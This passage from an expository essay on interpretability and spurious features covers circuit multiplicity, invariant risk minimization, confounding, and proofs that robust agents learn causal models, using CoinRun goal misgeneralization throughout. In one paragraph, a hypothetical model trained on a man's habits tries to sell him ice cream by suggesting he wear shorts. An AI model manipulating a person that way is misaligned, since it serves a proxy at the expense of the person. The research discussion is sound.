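If several explanations lead to the same predictions, it may not matter which one a researcher finds. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this in five Pythia models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by answering D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the words from groups that were common or rare in the models' training text and extracted 75 circuits.

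The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but the connections found for one group also helped with the others, and a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The different connections therefore may not mean that the models handled the words differently. As a check, the researchers trained other models to follow two rules that relied on different parts of the network, and their tests detected the difference.

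*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a careful analyst could reasonably make either way and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially, and proposes a method with stability guarantees.

What a circuit can show also depends on its level of detail. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components are consistent across inputs, but circuits for unrelated tasks contain mostly the same components. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from input to input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model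 was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### The case for inspecting networks anyway

A defender can accept these results and permit only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. The non-linear probes performed better on GPT-OSS-20B, but this only shows that they can decode more, not that what they decode affects the output. Still, small networks trained to repeat sequences have non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings but say they can't formally justify this preference. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task.

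Agreement between methods is also useful evidence if the methods have different weaknesses. In the maze network, replacing the activations, editing them by hand and moving the real cheese all changed the agent's behaviour in compatible ways. But agreement proves little if every method uses the same limited data. The small network ignores coins, yet on its training pictures a probe finds the coin, attribution assigns credit to a unit that responds to it, and the hypothesis "check for a coin" passes every swap.

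Prediction in new settings is a stronger test. The mappings that failed on new names didn't pass it, and neither did the attribution to coins in ordinary CoinRun levels. The maze edits did better because they sent the agent to places the researchers had chosen in advance. An explanation that passes isn't necessarily the only correct one, but Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants explanations for prediction and control may not need a unique one.

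### A definition that states its choices

The claim that a network uses a feature can be made testable by first stating three choices:

- the candidate features, such as the wall and the coin
- the interventions, such as showing the wall and the coin in all four combinations
- the permitted mappings, such as linear functions of one layer's activations

Let N(p) be the network's output for picture p. Suppose a permitted mapping picks out a part of the hidden values to represent feature X. Let N(p; X ← p′) be the output for p after that part takes its value from another picture, p′. Let p[X ← p′] be the picture p with X itself changed to match p′. The network uses X, relative to the three choices, if

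N(p; X ← p′) = N(p[X ← p′])

for nearly all pairs of pictures, including new pictures that played no role in finding the mapping. Changing X must also change the output in some of these pairs, and no other candidate may pass with the same part of the hidden values.

By this definition, the small network uses the wall but not the coin. It represents the coin, but adding or removing one never changes the output. The maze network's eleven channels would meet the definition only approximately, since replacing their values sometimes changed the agent's move even when the cheese was in the same place.

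We can use this definition in the confounding account, but we have to give up the idea that training leaves the network with one feature that it uses in every sense. On training pictures alone, the wall and the coin both pass with the same hidden value, h₁, so the last condition rules out both. The claim that the network relies on the wall is therefore about how it responds to combinations absent from training.

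The answer can also depend on which candidate features are considered. If they are only the wall and the coin, the wall may seem to explain the coin agent's moves. Adding "rightward direction" changes the answer for the actor, which kept running when it could pass through the wall, but not for the critic.

The account's assumption that the network's units match the nodes in the graph also fails. The graph has separate nodes for the wall and the coin, but h₁ is the sum of the two. A network whose output was h₁ would also give 2 for the picture with both objects and 0 for the picture with neither. It would give 1 for a picture with only a wall or only a coin, so it would have learned a mixture of the intended feature and the proxy.

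## Is a feature spurious in itself or only relative to a deployment?

An agent that heads for the end of every CoinRun level does as well as one that heads for the coin, as long as the coin stays beside the wall at the end. Researchers often call the end of the level a "spurious" feature, but whether it is spurious before anyone moves a coin depends on what they mean by the word.

### Four meanings of one word

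Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the correlation comes from chance or a common cause. Most machine learning researchers use the word differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 papers by the researchers' objections to spurious correlations. Only 12 (4 percent) relied on a causal definition. The most common objection was that the correlations don't generalize to new data (44 percent). Other objections were that the correlations are irrelevant to the task (36 percent), that they do harm (28 percent) and that a person wouldn't use them (18 percent). Some researchers raised more than one objection.

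Together with the statistical definition, these objections give four senses of "spurious":

1. The feature doesn't cause the outcome, so changing it would leave the outcome as it was.
2. The relation between the feature and the outcome is unstable, meaning that it differs between settings.
3. The designers didn't intend the system to use the feature, because they consider it irrelevant or because a person wouldn't use it.
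4. Using the feature does harm, either by lowering performance or by treating some people worse than others.

A feature can be spurious in one sense and not in another:

| Feature and use | Not a cause? | Unstable? | Unintended? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tides, used to estimate how bright the night is | Yes | No | No | No |
| Going right, when coins are always at the end | No | No | Yes | No |
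| Going right, when coins can be anywhere | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions of a minority group, used to detect abusive comments | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the tides reliably predict the brightness without affecting it. Going right, by contrast, does cause reward, although the position of the wall may not.

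The last row is also adapted from Bell and Wang. Minority groups are the target of much online abuse, so the correlation between mentioning a group and abuse is stable, but a filter that relies on it also removes innocent comments. Bell and Wang call this correlation "nonspurious", although mentioning a group doesn't make a comment abusive, so even a careful study of the word "spurious" can use stability as the test instead of causation.

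Formal definitions differ too. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, starts from the statistical sense but then defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Since such attributes do predict the label in the training data, the definition must refer to some other data, which it doesn't name. *UNMASK* (2026) uses only the training data and counts an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label whenever

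P(label | attribute) ≠ P(label)

Taken literally, this covers every informative feature, including the coin. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) instead defines the spurious part of the input as the part whose distribution for a given label differs between training and test. The same background can therefore be spurious for one test set and not for another. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified definition of a shortcut feature.

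### A colour that raises and lowers accuracy

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment that shows how much can depend on the deployment. They trained a network to tell whether a handwritten digit was low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), and deliberately made 25 percent of the labels wrong. They then coloured each picture red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80 percent of pictures in one training set, 90 percent in the other and only 10 percent in the test set.

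```
digit → label → colour
```

The label causes the colour, so repainting a picture would not change its label. The colour is a spurious feature without a confounder, because it and the label have no common cause.

Going by the digit is right 75 percent of the time everywhere. Going by the colour is right 85 percent of the time in training, if the two training sets are the same size. Suppose that a deployment mixes pictures coloured as in training with pictures coloured as in the test:

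| Share of pictures coloured as in training | Accuracy going by digit | Accuracy going by colour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 85% |
| 95% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 75% | 47.5% |
| 0% | 75% | 10% |

If m is the share of pictures coloured as in training, the colour rule is right with probability 0.85m + 0.10(1 − m). This is above 0.75 when m is greater than about 0.87. A designer who expects 95 percent of pictures to be coloured that way and cares only about average accuracy should therefore want the network to use the colour.

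The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the standard way relied mainly on colour. It classified 87.4 percent of training pictures correctly and only 17.1 percent of test pictures. Colour was still informative in the test, but the relation that the network had learned between colour and label no longer held. A rule that matched each colour to the opposite label would have been right 90 percent of the time.

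*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) describes the same dependence for photographs of boats. A blue background helps a classifier as long as the boats in the test data tend to have one, and the advantage disappears when backgrounds and boats vary independently.

### When the hidden cause differs between places

Kirk and Krueger argued in 2022 that training on many settings can fail to expose unstable features when the model can't observe a cause that varies between settings. In their example, a man buys ice cream mostly when the sun shines. On days when he wears shorts, he buys it 77 percent of the time in a sunny place and 38 percent of the time in a gloomier one.

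Suppose a model trains on equal numbers of shorts-wearing days from both places, and the data doesn't record which place each day came from. The model will learn the average, 57.5 percent, which is wrong by 19.5 points in each place. More data from the same mixture won't help, even though half of it comes from the place where the model will be used. The model needs either a training mixture with the same share of sunny days as the deployment, or information about the place or the weather.

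Kirk and Krueger were concerned about large models that learn to predict a fixed dataset and then have to act. A model trained only on the man's habits might try to sell him ice cream by suggesting that he put on shorts. That suggestion would break the link between shorts and sunshine that its prediction depended on.

The argument doesn't apply to the coin game, where the coin is visible and more varied levels do give the agent what it needs.

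Several readers replied in the online discussion. One objected that a neural network can infer a hidden cause from its other effects, such as whether the man is wearing sunscreen. Suppose that he wears it on 95 percent of sunny days and 5 percent of other days, whatever the place. The correct predictions for days when he wears shorts are then:

| What the model sees | Sunny place | Gloomy place | Difference |
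|---|---|---|---|
| Shorts only | 77% | 38% | 39 points |
| Shorts and sunscreen | 89% | 79% | 10 points |
| Shorts without sunscreen | 36% | 26% | 10 points |

In these invented figures, the extra clue removes about three-quarters of the difference between the places. The model only has to treat shorts as weaker evidence when there is no sunscreen, without identifying the hidden variable as sunshine. But sunscreen must be related to sunshine in the same way in both places. If people in the gloomy place wore sunscreen out of habit, the model would go wrong again.

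The reader had mentioned Gregor Mendel, who inferred hereditary factors that he couldn't observe. Kirk and Krueger replied that Mendel had needed to intervene to do so. They said that training a model on fixed data can produce guesses about hidden variables, but that identifying the right guess requires labels for the places or data from interventions.

Another reply was that models can learn about causation from their training text. They can read there that correlation is not causation and that the moon causes the tides, just as people get most of their scientific knowledge from books. A little further training on the model's own actions might then be enough. Kirk and Krueger found this plausible but doubted that the knowledge would be robust, or that a model would use it in its own reasoning. They were also wary of continual retraining, which might only teach the model correlations that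 hold until the environment next changes.

### What researchers have found since

Results since 2022 support both sides. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained models to play video games by copying more than 8,300 hours of human play. The models' causal reasoning improved with model size and the amount of data. This counts against the view that copying recorded behaviour leaves a model with permanent causal confusion.

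But adding recordings of the same kind doesn't provide information that they all lack. Bareinboim and colleagues show that copying an expert can match the expert's performance when no unobserved cause confounds the recordings and the learner sees what the expert's choices depended on. Without these conditions, more recordings would not restore the guarantee.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tested what happens when the hidden cause changes. Simulated robots learned to cross mazes by copying an expert while wind or ground tremors affected their movements. Under the training conditions, methods that used a misleading stand-in for the hidden cause did about as well as methods that adjusted for it, and sometimes appeared to do better. When the hidden cause changed, the success rate of every unadjusted method fell to nearly zero. The adjusted methods kept much more of their performance,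 except one that failed in the humanoid mazes with or without adjustment.

The kind of variation in training also matters. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), robots trained on randomly varied scenes succeeded in up to 91 percent of trials when those scenes resembled the test scenes. When the two differed most, the robots did about as well as robots trained without random variation.

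Large models trained on very varied data still make such mistakes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) lists 124 spurious correlations that mislead models trained on images and text. For example, a model may classify a person walking with ski poles as skiing.

### Stable across which environments?

Kirk and Krueger's argument leaves one way out, which is to tell the learning algorithm where each example came from. Invariant risk minimization, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, uses this information. It looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. If Φ(X) stands for the features that the network extracts from input X, and Y for the label, the condition is

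E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment, for each value h that occurs in all of them

The colour of the digits fails this test because it matches the label 80 percent of the time in one training set and 90 percent in the other. The shape passes because it matches 75 percent of the time in both. Standard training pools the two sets, which hides this difference. The new method penalizes a network when a different final step would work better for one of the sets. The resulting network classified 70.8 percent of training pictures and 66.9 percent of test pictures correctly. Compared with standard training, that is about 17 points lower on the training pictures and about 50 points higher on the test pictures.

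Arjovsky and colleagues connect this kind of stability to causation with a simple model in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best prediction of Y from X₁ is 1 × X₁ in every environment. From X₂, it is 0.95 × X₂ when σ² is 10 and 0.98 × X₂ when σ² is 20. That small difference shows that X₂ is an unstable predictor of Y. If someone sets X₂ to a million by hand, predictions from X₂ become absurd, while those from X₁ stay as good as before.

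However, the method can only find differences that its training environments contain. If the colour had matched the label 85 percent of the time in both training sets, it would have passed the test for stability, and the method would have had no reason to discard it. Dividing the coin agent's training levels into groups would not help either, because the coin is beside the wall in all of them. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that stability in training extends to new environments if the training environments are varied enough and number more than

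d − r + d/r

where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that the model keeps. With ten inputs and five features, this means at least eight environments. They often found two to be enough in practice, but have no such guarantee for non-linear networks.

The theory also needs a stated set of new environments, because any relation fails in some environment. Even the shape of the digit would mislead the network in a test where 75 percent of the labels were wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude such cases by allowing only "valid" interventions, which may change the inputs but must not change the average effect of the label's direct causes. A predictor is invariant across all the environments that valid interventions can produce if and only if it uses only those direct causes. Stable features are therefore the same as causal features, but only because of how Arjovsky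 and colleagues chose the set of environments.

Requiring stability can also discard useful information. No single rule for predicting ice cream sales from shorts works in both the sunny and the gloomy place, so the method would reject shorts as a feature. A shopkeeper who never leaves the sunny place would then lose information that helps predict sales there.

### What an agent must know to cope with every shift

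Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, approach the problem from the agent's side. They prove that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their main assumptions are:

1. The agent makes a decision that doesn't affect the parts of the environment on which its score depends. Forecasting qualifies, but CoinRun doesn't.
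2. The best policy depends on how likely different states of the environment are.
3. The agent does well after every local intervention, which changes a variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions. Moving an object in a game is an example.
4. The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so an agent that can manage without being told needs at least as much knowledge.

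The proof reconstructs the causal model from the point at which the agent changes its decision. In the barometer example, suppose that an agent decides whether to take a coat, without seeing the barometer. It scores 1 for taking a coat in a storm or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise, so it should take the coat when a storm is more than 50 percent likely.

An observer tells the agent that someone will set the air pressure low with probability q, and will otherwise guarantee a dry day. Storms follow on 60 percent of low-pressure days, so the chance of a storm is 0.6q. The agent will start taking the coat when 0.6q reaches 0.5, at q ≈ 0.83. An observer who sees the switch can work backwards and infer that low pressure brings storms with probability 0.5/0.83, or about 60 percent. Three more experiments complete the picture:

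| Set with probability q | Guaranteed otherwise | Value of q at the switch | Inferred chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure low | Dry day | 0.83 | 60% |
| Pressure normal | Storm | 0.53 | 5% |
| Barometer forced down | Storm | 0.60 | 16% |
| Barometer forced up | Storm | 0.60 | 16% |

The agent's choices show that pressure affects storms and the barometer doesn't. An agent that confused the two would switch at the wrong point in at least one experiment. The full proof applies the same idea to each variable in turn while fixing the others, and recovers all the arrows and probabilities that matter to the score. The proof works for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely balanced ones.

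The result also holds approximately for imperfect agents. If the agent may fall short of the best possible expected score by up to 0.05, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.79 and q = 0.875. An observer who assumed a perfect agent would then estimate the effect of low pressure at 57 to 63 percent. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small, and that weak causal links may become undetectable. They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for doing well under these changes.

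"Learned a causal model" here means the agent's choices under all the interventions contain the same information as the model. The theorem doesn't show that the network stores this information in a form we could find by inspecting it. It also doesn't directly cover the coin agent, whose moves affect its reward through the environment. Richens and Everitt expect they can extend the proof to such tasks, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up on such agents.

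The theorem limits shortcuts, because an agent that lacks the causal model must fail under some change in the set, although that change may never happen in its deployment. Richens and Everitt expect that if an agent copes with a smaller set of changes, its choices will reveal less causal knowledge.

### Does the intended goal settle the question?

An absolutist could reply that the end of the level is the wrong goal in any deployment because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. The agent would miss the coin if someone moved it, and this is true even if nobody ever does, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. The 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization is less absolute, since it requires the agent to earn little reward in some new setting.

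The intended goal fixes how reward depends on what happens, so it rules out changes that would amount to a different task. Arjovsky and colleagues' valid interventions play a similar role for labels. In the coin game, the absolutist could consider every conceivable level in which touching the coin, and nothing else, earns the reward, and call a feature spurious if relying on it fails in any of them.

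By that standard, almost everything the agent could use is spurious. The agent sees only pictures, and even the picture of a coin would fail as a cue, because some conceivable levels have invisible coins and others have coins painted on the background. Jumping would fail in a level with reversed gravity. Bell and Wang make the general point that no correlation holds in all possible distributions, so requiring this would make every correlation spurious.

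The absolutist view also fails to distinguish what an agent pursues from what it uses as evidence. If the coin is out of view on a long level, an agent that wanted only the coin could reasonably go right to look for it, as long as coins are usually there. The intended goal requires this agent to turn back if it passes a coin, but doesn't determine how much it should rely on direction as evidence of the coin's location. In the yellow line experiment, the intended goal determines even less, because the designers had never chosen between colour and shape.

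The relativist answer is therefore better for features, but designers must decide how to weigh the settings as well as which ones to include. With the coloured digits, going by colour is worse than going by shape in the worst case, where its accuracy can fall to 10 percent, but better on average if designers expect 95 percent of the pictures to be ordinary. Designers who use minimax regret training also make both choices, since they supply a space of levels and train for the worst case within it.

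Designers often don't know where people will use a system, which makes the relativist answer harder to apply. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which distributions a model should generalize to. Some ask only for "natural" shifts or "real-world scenarios", which could mean photographs from another city or another continent. One could instead claim that the end of the level is spurious for levels where the coin can be anywhere within reach. This claim is narrower, but researchers can test it by moving the coin.
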